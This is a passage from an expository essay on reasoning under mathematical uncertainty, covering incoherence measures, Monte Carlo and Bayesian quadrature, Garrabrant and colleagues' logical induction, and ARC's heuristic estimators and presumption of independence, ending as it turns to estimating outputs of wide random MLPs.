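That conclusion needs some care when a reasoner also has credences in combinations of outcomes. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, describe an agent with a credence of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B without A", 0.9 in B and 0.2 in not-B. The textbook ratio for the credence in A given B is 0.4/0.9, or 4/9. With stakes of at most one dollar per bet, adopting 4/9 raises the agent's sure loss from 10 cents to about 14, whereas a conditional credence of 0.5 leaves it at 10. The problem is the 0.9, which exceeds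 the agent's total credence of 0.8 in the two ways B can be true. Dividing by that total instead gives 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. An incoherent reasoner can therefore follow Bayes' rule, but may have several versions of it to choose from, some of which increase its sure loss.

### Learning from random draws

The main result for mathematical uncertainty is a corollary about a reasoner who keeps applying Bayes' rule to learn an unknown parameter $\theta$ with finitely many dimensions. The reasoner starts with a "pseudo-prior", a density that may be incoherent but is positive everywhere. The corollary assumes that the observations are independent draws from the same distribution given $\theta$, that different values of $\theta$ imply different distributions, and that the likelihood (the probabilities of the data given $\theta$) is coherent. As data accumulate, with probability 1 the reasoner's distribution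 concentrates on the true value of $\theta$ and its neutral rate of incoherence tends to 0.

The statistician can now dismiss the Stooge. She knows that the region is the inscribed square and that $\theta$ is $2/\pi$, and she admits that any spread of credence over other values is incoherent. She can still start from the uniform density and count points. The table shows a hypothetical run, with the mean of her distribution as her prevision for $2/\pi$. The true value is about 0.6366.

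| Draws | Points in the square | Prevision for $2/\pi$ | Neutral rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5000 | 0.1366 | 0.289 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.6667 | 0.0300 | 0.131 |
| 100 | 64 | 0.6373 | 0.0006 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 620 | 0.6198 | 0.0169 | 0.015 |

These are the same calculations she would have done with the Stooge's help. But because she no longer has to feign ignorance, she can choose a starting density consistent with the five decimals she knows. The proposal permits this but provides no method for doing so.

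The neutral rate in the table rises between 100 and 1,000 draws. The estimate after 100 draws was close partly by luck, and the corollary guarantees improvement only in the limit. The statistician can't calculate her own rate without knowing $2/\pi$. She does know the standard deviation, which describes her uncertainty well in this run, but the corollary does not establish whether it will do so after any given number of draws.

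### Whether the corollary covers quadrature

The conditions of the corollary suit the circle example, which uses Monte Carlo sampling, but not the quadrature methods at the centre of probabilistic numerics. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, which generally can't be described by a finite list of parameters. The observations are values of $f$ at different chosen points, so they are not independent draws from one distribution, and a second evaluation at the same point adds no information.

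The condition on the likelihood causes a deeper problem. In the worked example, putting 0 into the formula shows that $f(0)$ is exactly 1. By the standard that Seidenfeld and colleagues accept, the only coherent credence that $f(0)$ equals 1 is therefore 1. But a Gaussian process conditioned on a guess about the integral spreads credence over many values of $f(0)$. The likelihood is therefore incoherent as well as the prior, so the corollary does not guarantee that Bayes' rule will correct the incoherence.

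Quadrature does reduce the neutral rate in practice. For the false claim that $F$ exceeds 1.2, the rate equals the credence, which fell sharply as the number of evaluations rose from 13 to 61. But this happens because the trapezoid rule converges to the integral of any continuous function as the spacing shrinks, a fact of ordinary numerical analysis that does not involve credences. Someone who holds the incoherence view can still welcome such methods, so long as the argument for them comes from theorems of this kind.

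Even Monte Carlo meets the conditions only if the draws are truly random. Most computers use pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value called the seed. Given the program and the seed, each draw is as determined as a digit of pi. A reasoner who knows both and gives a draw a 64 per cent chance of landing in the square is therefore incoherent about the draw too. The corollary would apply strictly to points chosen by a physical process such as radioactive decay, though replacing a good pseudorandom generator with such a process probably wouldn't make much difference to what anyone should believe.

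One commenter in an online discussion of the proposal raised the broader worry that sampling may not be the most important way to learn mathematics. Mathematicians also use known or suspected facts to constrain their expectations about other facts. For example, someone who comes to suspect that two programs always give the same output has reason to bring their credences about the two outputs closer together, even without drawing a sample. The commenter thought the missing piece was an algorithm for making such adjustments to incoherent credences.

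### Incoherence and accuracy

For a single mathematical constant, the neutral rate $|c-P(X)|$ is the distance between the reasoner's estimate and the truth, so becoming less incoherent is the same as becoming more accurate. With ordinary uncertainty the two differ. A forecaster who gives rain a 90 per cent chance on a day that stays dry is inaccurate, but may be perfectly coherent. In mathematics they are the same because the truth is the only coherent option. Calling the credences incoherent explains why they are defective even before anyone knows the answer, and connects them to a theory of betting, but it doesn't give the reasoner a target separate from the truth.

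De Finetti argued for coherence from accuracy as well as from betting. In the accuracy argument, a forecaster is penalized by the squared difference between each forecast and the result, and forecasts are incoherent if some other set would receive a lower penalty in every possible state. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note that the two arguments lead to the same concept of coherence. They also give conditions under which the squared penalty can be replaced by another strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty that forecasters expect to minimize only by reporting their actual credences. This agreement leaves open how to rank incoherent credences, which is all that matters for mathematical claims.

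Later work on measuring incoherence has mostly been about how to rank incoherent credences. With several bets, the loss can be divided by the sum of the stakes or by the largest stake. De Bona and Staffel object to using the sum because the worst error then determines the result. An agent with zero credence in a tautology, for example, would get the same score whatever their other credences were. De Bona and Staffel prefer to cap each stake at 1. The largest sure loss then equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. They acknowledge that no strictly proper scoring rule corresponds to this distance.

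A remote digit of pi illustrates the consequences, although De Bona and Staffel define their measure for propositional logic, so applying it to arithmetic goes beyond their paper. If arithmetic counts as logic, the only coherent credences are 1 in the true digit and 0 in the other nine. A person who gives each digit a credence of 1/10 is then incoherent, and so is one who gives every digit 0.

| Credence in each digit | Neutral rate, sum of stakes | Neutral rate, largest stake | Total squared error |
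|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The person with ten credences of 0 is much less incoherent by the measure that De Bona and Staffel prefer. Yet that person would give away all ten 100-dollar tickets and be certain to pay out 100 dollars. An opponent could arrange this without knowing any digits of pi. The person with credences of 1/10 could lose 180 dollars, but only to an opponent who already knew the digit. All the betting measures assume an opponent who has finished every relevant calculation, but a person with limited computing power will mostly bet against others who haven't worked out the digit either.

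## The view that logical uncertainty needs its own theory

An opponent who knows a remote digit of pi can win money by betting on it against anyone who doesn't. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) therefore limit the opponent's computing power as well as the reasoner's. They ask whether any efficient betting strategy could keep taking the reasoner's money forever while risking only a fixed amount. From this single test they derive standards for credences about theorems, programs and the reasoner's own later opinions. In their view, ordinary probability theory cannot supply such standards because it leaves no room for uncertainty about logical facts.

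### Why coherence is too strong and coherence in the limit too weak

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine someone who wants to know which of two programs will run faster on a particular dataset, without taking the time to run both. A coherent distribution can't describe this person's beliefs, because it already gives probability 1 to the true result of each run, as someone might after thinking forever.

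*Logical Induction* has a shorter version of the argument. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7" is a logical consequence of arithmetic, and the probability axioms require at least as much credence in the digit being a 7 as in 1 + 1 = 2. Hacking and others suggested enforcing such requirements only after someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this gives no guidance before the proof, when people may already suspect a connection they can't prove.

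Coherence in the limit has the same gap, since it allows arbitrary credences until the program has finished. Inductive coherence was an attempt to fill it. The definition concerns sequences of sentences that a program can list in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed to reach the nth sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If $M_n(\phi)$ is the probability of sentence $\phi$ at step $n$, there are three conditions:

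- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence in a sequence provably implies the next, $M_n(\phi_n)$ converges.
- If, for every $n$, there is a proof that exactly one of $\phi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$ is true, then $M_n(\phi_n)+M_n(\psi_n)+M_n(\chi_n)$ tends to 1.

The condition on sums implies that $M_n(\phi_n)$ tends to 1 if every $\phi_n$ is a theorem and the other two sentences are contradictions. So when a fast program can list true statements about slow programs, their probabilities must approach 1 as the program lists them, however long the proofs are. But the conditions don't require probabilities to match frequencies. A person who gave 0.91 to a 7 and 0.01 to each other digit, at every remote position of pi, would meet the condition on sums. Logical induction is a stronger criterion that implies inductive coherence and also deals with frequencies.

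### Prices, traders and exploitation

The criterion describes a market that runs forever. On day $n$, a deductive process outputs a finite list of proved sentences, $D_n$, which grows from day to day. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

On each day $n$, the reasoner computes a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\phi$. This price is the reasoner's credence in $\phi$, and the reasoner must buy or sell at that price a share worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise.

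A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into orders to buy and sell. One strategy compares the price of $\phi$ with that of "not not $\phi$", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. It can make money without any information about whether $\phi$ is true. An efficient trader must produce its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a strategy can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

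The value of a trader's shares may be unclear, because many of the sentences have no proof yet. The definition therefore considers every "world" that remains possible, meaning every way of marking sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with $D_n$. The trader's plausible net worth on day $n$ is its cash plus the value of its shares in each of these worlds. If $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$ and $W$ gives its value in a world, the relevant set is

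$$\left\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big) : n\ge 1,\ W \text{ agrees with } D_n\right\}.$$

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose a market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the proof appears on day 4.

| Day | Shares held | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
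|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.50 | +1.50 |
| 4 | 4 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| 100 | 100 | +50.00 | +50.00 |

The trader never risks more than 1.50 dollars and its gains have no limit, so it exploits this market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is a theorem, but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is. Ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars. Once the theorem is proved, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world.

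This test is weaker than the Dutch book because the opponent has limited computing power and must be able to win without limit, not just once. Anyone can write a trader with the true value of Savage's digit built in, and it will probably make some money, but to exploit the market it would need an endless supply of mispriced sentences and a fast way to find them. The lower bound also excludes a trader that buys 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000. It might profit on every batch, but the amount at risk would grow without limit.

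### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. Setting each day's prices is difficult because they must take account of the traders' orders, which depend on the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, no price would stop the trading. But if the trader's orders change continuously with the price, from buying at low prices to selling at high ones, there must be a price in between at which the trader places no order.

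To find such prices for many sentences at once, the algorithm uses a rule that raises the price of whatever a trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell:

$$p'(\phi)=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p(\phi)+T_\phi(p))\big).$$

Here $T_\phi(p)$ is the number of shares of $\phi$ that the trader orders at prices $p$. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade $\phi$, buys it for a dollar or sells it for nothing, and none of these can make a profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices to keep the trader's gain on day $n$ below $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. The trader's total gain is then less than one dollar.

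To defeat all efficient traders together, the algorithm lists them and combines them into a fund that includes the first $n$ traders on day $n$. Each trader appears once for every whole-dollar budget $b$, and the algorithm scales down any order that could make that copy lose more than $b$. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$. If any one trader could exploit the prices, the fund could too, because the other traders' losses would cost it at most two dollars. But the prices keep the fund's total gain below one dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

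The prices are a compromise among traders. Suppose one trader has weight 1/2 and orders $0.6-p$ shares at price $p$, while another has weight 1/4 and orders $0.2-p$. The fund's order is $0.35-0.75p$, which is zero at a price of about 0.47. A trader that keeps losing money uses up its smaller budgets and gradually loses influence. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that a computer can meet the criterion.

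### What the criterion implies about unfinished computations

Suppose that a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. Running it on any particular input would prove the claim for that input. A fast program can list these claims for input 1, input 2 and so on, even if the slow program would take far too long to run. The provability induction theorem implies that the price of the $n$th claim on day $n$ approaches 1. If it kept falling below, say, 0.95, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

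A related theorem shows that the sum of the prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" must approach 1, even while nobody can tell which is right. If two programs always give the same output, and each case is provable, the prices of matching claims about them must also approach each other. This provides a method for the kind of adjustment that the commenter on Seidenfeld and colleagues' proposal found missing. Similarly, if a fast program lists programs that all eventually halt, the prices of the claims that they halt approach 1. For a list of programs that never halt, the price of the claim that the nth will halt within $f(n)$ steps approaches 0, for any computable function $f$.

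Remote digits of pi need a different theorem, because only some of the claims "this digit is a 7" are true. Garrabrant and colleagues use digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, because an efficient trader has time to compute the nth digit of pi by day $n$. The claims are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10 if a tenth of them are true in the long run, both overall and within every infinite subsequence that an efficient method could select using the market's prices. If they are, the price of the nth claim on day $n$ approaches 1/10. If the price were repeatedly below 0.08, for instance, a trader could buy at those times, and about a tenth of its shares would pay a dollar, for an average profit of at least 2 cents a share.

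So this view gives a reason to assign each digit a credence of 1/10 rather than 0. If all ten prices were 0, a trader could buy all ten shares for nothing and collect a dollar at each position. But the theorem assumes that these digits are unpredictable. Yuan noted in 2016 that it was still an open problem whether pi is normal in base 10. Normality would make its digits evenly distributed in the long run, but the theorem needs them to be unpredictable at particular, very sparse positions. If an efficient method could find a pattern there, the prices would have to follow it instead.

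The calibration theorems also have conditions. Suppose each sentence in a sequence has a proof or a disproof, and we select those priced between, for example, 0.75 and 0.85 on the day in question. If we select infinitely many and the fraction that are true converges, its limit is between 0.75 and 0.85. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still returns close to that range infinitely often.

Garrabrant and colleagues use an example to show why a stronger result is impossible. Sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a block says that the same remote digit of pi is even. A credence of 1/2 in each sentence is reasonable. But the 1,000 sentences in the fourth block are either all true or all false, so after that block the fraction of true sentences among the first 1,111 is either at least 90 per cent or at most 10 per cent. A good reasoner can therefore look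 badly calibrated for long periods. The average error does tend to zero on selections of sentences spaced widely enough for an efficient program to learn whether the earlier ones were true before the reasoner must assign the next credence.

Coherence returns in the long run. The price of each sentence converges, because if it kept swinging between two levels, a trader could exploit it by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices form a coherent distribution, which assigns probability 1 to theorems and intermediate probabilities to sentences that the axioms leave undecided. Programs can approach this distribution but not compute it, which fits Mercier and colleagues' result that probabilities can be definable without being computable.

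Garrabrant and colleagues support their criterion by comparing it with a list of 17 properties that researchers had wanted from such a theory. They designed it for computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more properties on the list followed. Some of the others can't be added. For example, Haim Gaifman wanted credence in a general claim to approach 1 as the reasoner checks more of its instances. No computable process can combine this with coherence in the limit, so logical inductors lack this property.

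### Credences about the reasoner's own credences

A logical inductor also assigns prices to claims about its own current and future prices. It can do this because a program computes the prices, so arithmetic can express claims about them. Over time, its prices for claims about its current prices become accurate.

This could lead to paradox when a sentence is about its own price. Suppose the $n$th sentence in a sequence is "my price on day $n$ is below 80 cents". As $n$ grows, that sentence's price on day $n$ approaches 80 cents, and gets so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it will fall on.

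Another theorem is that, in the long run, the reasoner's credence in a sentence today matches the credence it expects to have on a later day. Suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that tomorrow's credence in some output will be 0.9 and a 75 per cent chance that it will be 0.1. Today's credence should then be $0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.1=0.3$. The self-trust theorem is, roughly, that the reasoner's credence in a sentence, conditional on its later credence being above 0.95, should already be at least about 0.95. The exact statement allows for paradoxical sentences, where the reasoner has good reason to distrust its later credence.

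*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, applies the theory to programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Within a fixed search budget, it either finds a proof or doesn't. A program using a logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the other's cooperation and revise it as the search continues.

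### The place of numerical methods

Garrabrant and colleagues see probabilistic numerics as similar in spirit to their own work but different in scope. A numerical method gives a probabilistic answer to a particular numerical question, while a logical inductor must assign a credence to every sentence of a formal language. They concede that probabilistic integration is a practical tool and that logical induction isn't.

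On this view, numerical methods can succeed without a general theory because their subject supplies a prior. For example, someone integrating a smooth function can choose a Gaussian process that suits it. That prior covers the function's values and quantities derived from them, such as the integral, but not whether some unrelated program halts or what the reasoner will believe tomorrow. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* starts without a prior designed for a particular subject. When connected to a theorem prover, it receives only facts such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", and from these the prices it assigns to sentences come to reflect the patterns of arithmetic.

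The two approaches can be combined. The claim that the integral $F$ exceeds 1.2 can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, and a trader can carry out Bayesian quadrature. If quadrature gave reliably better credences than the market on an endless list of integrals, a trader that used it could keep making money, so the prices would have to improve. In the discussion below Yuan's article, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued similarly that if an efficient algorithm could reproduce the way mathematicians make good guesses, a logical inductor's prices would have to become at least as accurate. He also argued that the prices would pick up analogies between two fields when fast programs can list matching claims in each. Another participant, Mike Shulman, doubted that many real mathematical analogies can be written as such lists.

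A general theory could incorporate good numerical methods in this way, but it contributes nothing to their design. Someone who only needs to compute integrals would still have to choose a prior and check the error bars.

### Whether the ordinary axioms are enough

Some readers of *Logical Induction* doubted that a new theory was needed. One critic argued online that a person who can't finish a calculation can still spread credence over the possible answers and obey the usual axioms. A bookmaker who knew this person's limits might keep winning money from them, but the same can happen with empirical uncertainty, and the person could eventually refuse to bet.

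A defender of the theory pointed out that a Dutch book argument is convincing only if the bookmaker is as ignorant as the agent. Nobody is irrational just for losing to a bookmaker with inside information about a horse race. With calculations, it is harder to say what counts as inside information. Suppose an agent has measured two sides of a right-angled triangle. A bookmaker who works out the third side and bets on it could be exposing the agent's incoherence or using inside information. Even adding 0.75 and 0.30 to find that their sum exceeds 1 is a very short calculation, and the defender saw no difference in principle between the two cases. The defender proposed that a reasoner learn to avoid logical mistakes in the same way as empirical ones. It should be able to avoid easy Dutch books from the start, but may lose a limited amount of money to harder ones before it learns.

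The critic could avoid incoherence by adding possible states, as the inference view does when it treats the integrand as unknown. The added states can include ones in which two programs differ, until someone proves that the programs always agree. But the axioms allow any credence in those states, from almost 0 to almost 1. They don't supply the prior that someone who has seen the programs agree a thousand times would need to treat past agreement as evidence of future agreement.

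Garrabrant and colleagues explain why Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, an obvious candidate, is unsuitable for arithmetic. The prior covers every computable sequence of observations and favours simple ones. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and the prior's probability that the first n are all true tends to zero as n grows. Conditioning on the axioms then means dividing by ever smaller numbers, which may give unreasonable results. By contrast, a logical inductor's limiting probability for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list stays above some positive number, however many of the axioms are included.

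The defenders give up something the critic may value, since a logical inductor's prices need not obey the probability axioms on any particular day. On day 17, for example, it might assign 0.12 to "$\phi$ and $\psi$" but only 0.01 to $\psi$, which would make the usual conditional probability of $\phi$ given $\psi$ equal to 12. The theory caps this ratio at 1. Prices conditioned on a new axiom in this way still form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms, so a version of conditionalization survives.

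*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies the betting test to a finite set of statements at a single time. It was developed for language models, which may give different credences when a question is reworded. The opponent can use only the logical relations that a chosen inference system has certified. Exploitability is the largest profit the opponent can guarantee when the stakes sum to at most 1. The paper also defines versions with a restricted class of traders.

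This definition changes the verdict on the two people in the earlier example about a remote digit of pi. Suppose the inference system has certified only that exactly one of the ten digits is correct. Credences of 1/10 in each digit then have exploitability 0. Ten credences of 0 have exploitability 0.1, because an opponent can buy a tenth of a share in each digit for nothing. If the system later computes the digit, the exploitability of the first set of credences rises from 0 to 0.9 unless the person changes them.

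## The view that estimates should come from arguments about structure

The function $f$ in the quadrature example is the product of $e^{-x^2}$ and $e^{-\sin^2(3x)}$. Between −3 and 3, the area under $e^{-x^2}$ is about 1.7724. The other factor rises and falls in a regular cycle, with an average of about 0.64504. If the two factors are unrelated, the integral $F$ should be about

$$1.7724\times0.64504\approx1.1433,$$

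which matches the true value to four decimal places. This estimate doesn't require evaluating $f$ anywhere. Bayesian quadrature, which ignores the formula, was still off by 0.064 after 13 evaluations.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. They try to estimate a quantity from the structure of its definition, without generalizing from sampled values. Their main motive is to estimate how often a neural network would do something harmful, even when the event is too rare to appear in tests.

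### The presumption of independence

Multiplying the two averages relied on what Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the presumption of independence. If nothing is known about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, the default estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

and anyone who finds a connection should revise it. Mathematicians already argue this way informally, for instance when they treat the primes as a random set. The mathematician Terence Tao stated the principle in nearly the same form in 2012.

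The presumption of independence can give a wrong estimate even in a tiny problem. Christiano and colleagues describe a logic circuit with three random input bits, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is 1. The presumption gives each gate a 3/8 probability of being 1, so the estimated probability that the output is 1 is $2\times\frac38\times\frac58=\frac{30}{64}$. But the gates share an input and usually have the same value, and the true probability is 16/64, because the output is 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs.

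Fermat's last theorem is a more dramatic case. It says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. For a given $a$, take the $a^n$ whole numbers just above $a^n$, up to $2a^n$. Exactly $a$ of them have the form $a^n+b^n$ with $b\le a$. About $(\sqrt[n]{2}-1)a$ of them, rounded down, are perfect $n$th powers. If having one property is independent of having the other, the expected number of solutions for this $a$ is

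$$a^n\cdot\frac{a}{a^n}\cdot\frac{\lfloor(\sqrt[n]{2}-1)a\rfloor}{a^n}=\frac{\lfloor(\sqrt[n]{2}-1)a\rfloor}{a^{n-1}}.$$

For $n=4$, combining all values of $a$ gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists. Finding no solution at $a=6$ lowers this to 2.3 per cent. Any solution with a common factor would come from a smaller solution, and allowing for this lowers the chance to 1.4 per cent. Further corrections raise it to 2.2 per cent.

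For $n=3$, the terms shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, and the argument gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. But there is none, because algebra shows that every large solution would have to come from smaller ones, and there are no small ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The percentages cover chance, meaning how the numbers happen to fall if the independence assumptions hold, but not defeasibility, the possibility that someone will find a connection the argument missed.

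### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a formally defined quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and returns an estimate $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$. It is modeled on a proof checker and, like one, doesn't search for arguments. But a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof, while a heuristic estimator must always return its best estimate from the arguments so far. If $Y$ is 1 when some claim is true and 0 otherwise, the estimate serves as a credence in the claim.

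*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of adding up the sixth decimals of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. With no information about particular digits, the estimator treats each value from 0 to 9 as equally likely. These values average 4.5, so the estimate of the sum is $20\times4.5=90$. If the estimator then receives a proof that $10.049875^2<101<10.049876^2$, the sixth decimal of $\sqrt{101}$ must be 5, and the estimate becomes $5+19\times4.5=90.5$. The table shows how the estimate changes as more proofs arrive in order.

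| Digits proved | Sum of proved digits | Estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 5 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 90 |
| 4 | 19 | 91 |
| 10 | 37 | 82 |
| 20 | 78 | 78 |

The first proof moves the estimate away from the true total of 78. Christiano and colleagues (2022) accept that valid arguments will sometimes do this by chance. Someone could also do it on purpose by proving only the two 9s and the two 8s among the digits, which would raise the estimate to 106. It is an open question whether an estimator should detect such a selection or whether the blame lies with whoever supplied the arguments.

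A later essay from ARC describes these probabilities as the best guesses of a smart gambler with limited computing power, and gives a 50 per cent chance that the trillionth digit of pi is even. This gambler is close to Savage's bettor. Logical inductors are also meant for such a reasoner, but they would come to rely on heuristic arguments only after those arguments have predicted well, whereas a heuristic estimator should respond to a good argument the first time it is given one.

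### The proposed properties

Nobody has yet built a satisfactory general estimator, so much of the work has been on which properties such an estimator should have. Four of the proposed properties have formal statements that apply to any quantities $X$ and $Y$.

| Property | Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | If the estimates of $X$ and $Y$ given $\Pi$ are $x$ and $y$, the estimate of $aX+bY$ given $\Pi$ is $ax+by$ | The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates |
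| Respect for proofs | If $\Pi$ includes a suitable version of a proof that $Y\ge0$, then $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\ge0$ | Estimates stay within proved bounds |
| Iterated estimation | $\mathbb{G}(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi')=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi')$ when $\Pi'\subseteq\Pi$ | The estimator can't predict which way further arguments will move it |
| Error orthogonality | If $e$ is the error in the estimate of $Y$ given $\Pi$, and $x$ is the estimate of $X$ given $\Pi_1$, then $\mathbb{G}(e\,x\mid\Pi_2)=0$ when $\Pi_1,\Pi_2\subseteq\Pi$ | Estimates from the same or fewer arguments don't help to predict its errors |

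Linearity excludes the policy of taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest values not yet ruled out. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are two bits that are hard to compute. Exactly one of the four combinations is correct, but the midpoint policy gives each a probability of 1/2. An opponent could sell the estimator four tickets at 50 cents each, one for each combination, that pay one dollar if that combination is correct. The opponent would collect 2 dollars and pay out 1. An estimator with the first two properties avoids this Dutch book once it has the proof that exactly one combination is correct. It doesn't have to be logically omniscient, and need not even return 4 for $2\cdot2$ without an argument.

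In the square-root example, iterated estimation applies between the proofs about $\sqrt{101}$ and $\sqrt{102}$. The estimator's forecast of its next estimate should then be 90.5, although that estimate will be 90. Logical inductors satisfy a similar condition in the long run, but here it should hold at every stage.

Error orthogonality is stricter. If the estimate of the total tended to be too low whenever the estimate for the digit of $\sqrt{101}$ was high, adding some multiple of the digit's estimate would improve the estimate of the total. A good estimator would already have made that adjustment.

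In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues also required that the estimator give constants their correct values, that irrelevant or repeated arguments leave its estimates unchanged, and that it apply the presumption of independence. With linearity and respect for proofs, this made six properties, and they knew of no estimator that had them all.

### Obstacles found in 2024

A program can satisfy iterated estimation trivially. It could check whether the expression it is given has the form $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$, and if so, ignore the extra arguments and return $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi')$. It would then have the property even if its estimates of everything else were poor. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether this trick still works for an estimator that must also be linear and respect proofs. They also point out that the property is hard to use as a guide to design, because every instance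 of it involves the estimator's own code.

They therefore tried a condition that can be tested from outside. Given a distribution of problems, an estimate $g(Y)$ is accurate with respect to a predictor $X$ if the average of $(Y-g(Y))X$ over those problems is zero. Linear regression on the available predictors satisfies this condition. Bayesian quadrature uses the same mathematics, where the prior is the distribution of problems and the function values are the predictors. Its posterior mean, $z^\top K^{-1}y$, is the regression estimate of the integral. The covariance function gives the entries of $K$ directly, but in other problems these entries can be very hard to compute.

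One such problem is to find the expected product of jointly normal variables with mean zero. For four variables with covariances $C_{ij}$, the answer is

$$C_{12}C_{34}+C_{13}C_{24}+C_{14}C_{23},$$

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Twenty variables have 654,729,075 such pairings. A practical estimate might add up only some of the terms, chosen so that the sum is quick to compute. To combine two of these partial sums by regression, one needs to know how many pairings they share.

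Christiano and colleagues prove that finding this number is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. No known algorithm does that efficiently. In the proof, they turn a formula into two sets of pairings whose overlap has one member for each way of making the formula true. The result covers only linear combinations of the two estimates, but they conjecture that no efficient nonlinear combination would work either. Random sampling can find an approximately accurate combination, but it may take exponentially long when the two sets of pairings are nearly the same.

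Accuracy also conflicted with common sense in estimating the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is like the determinant but without the minus signs, so it can't be negative if every entry is zero or positive. Yet regression on three reasonable estimates sometimes gave a negative answer for such a matrix. Christiano and colleagues thought the most serious problem was that the choice of distribution seemed arbitrary, which is also a common objection to choices of prior. They gave up on accuracy as a replacement for the original properties.

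### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more practical test. According to its *Competing with sampling*, a good estimator should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same computing time, but should work "mechanistically". ARC has no formal definition of this term, but it roughly means that the estimator never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

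Suppose a program takes $n$ bits as input, and a simple argument gives 0 as an estimate of its average output. If someone runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns $100/2^n$, because it counts 1 for each of those hundred inputs and still uses 0 for the rest of the $2^n$. ARC believes that if the program does always return 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator may return 1 only after receiving that explanation.

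This seems too strict as a general rule for forming credences, since a hundred randomly chosen results are strong evidence about the rest. The rule makes more sense for rare events. If an event requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Estimating that by sampling the event directly would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million runs in total.

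### Cumulant propagation

In May 2026 the group reported a substantial success by this test in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). They studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network in which each layer multiplies a list of $n$ numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed activation function to each result. The number $n$ is the network's width. The researchers drew the weights independently at random and estimated each network's average output over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. This average is an integral in $n$ dimensions, and Bayesian quadrature does badly in high dimensions.

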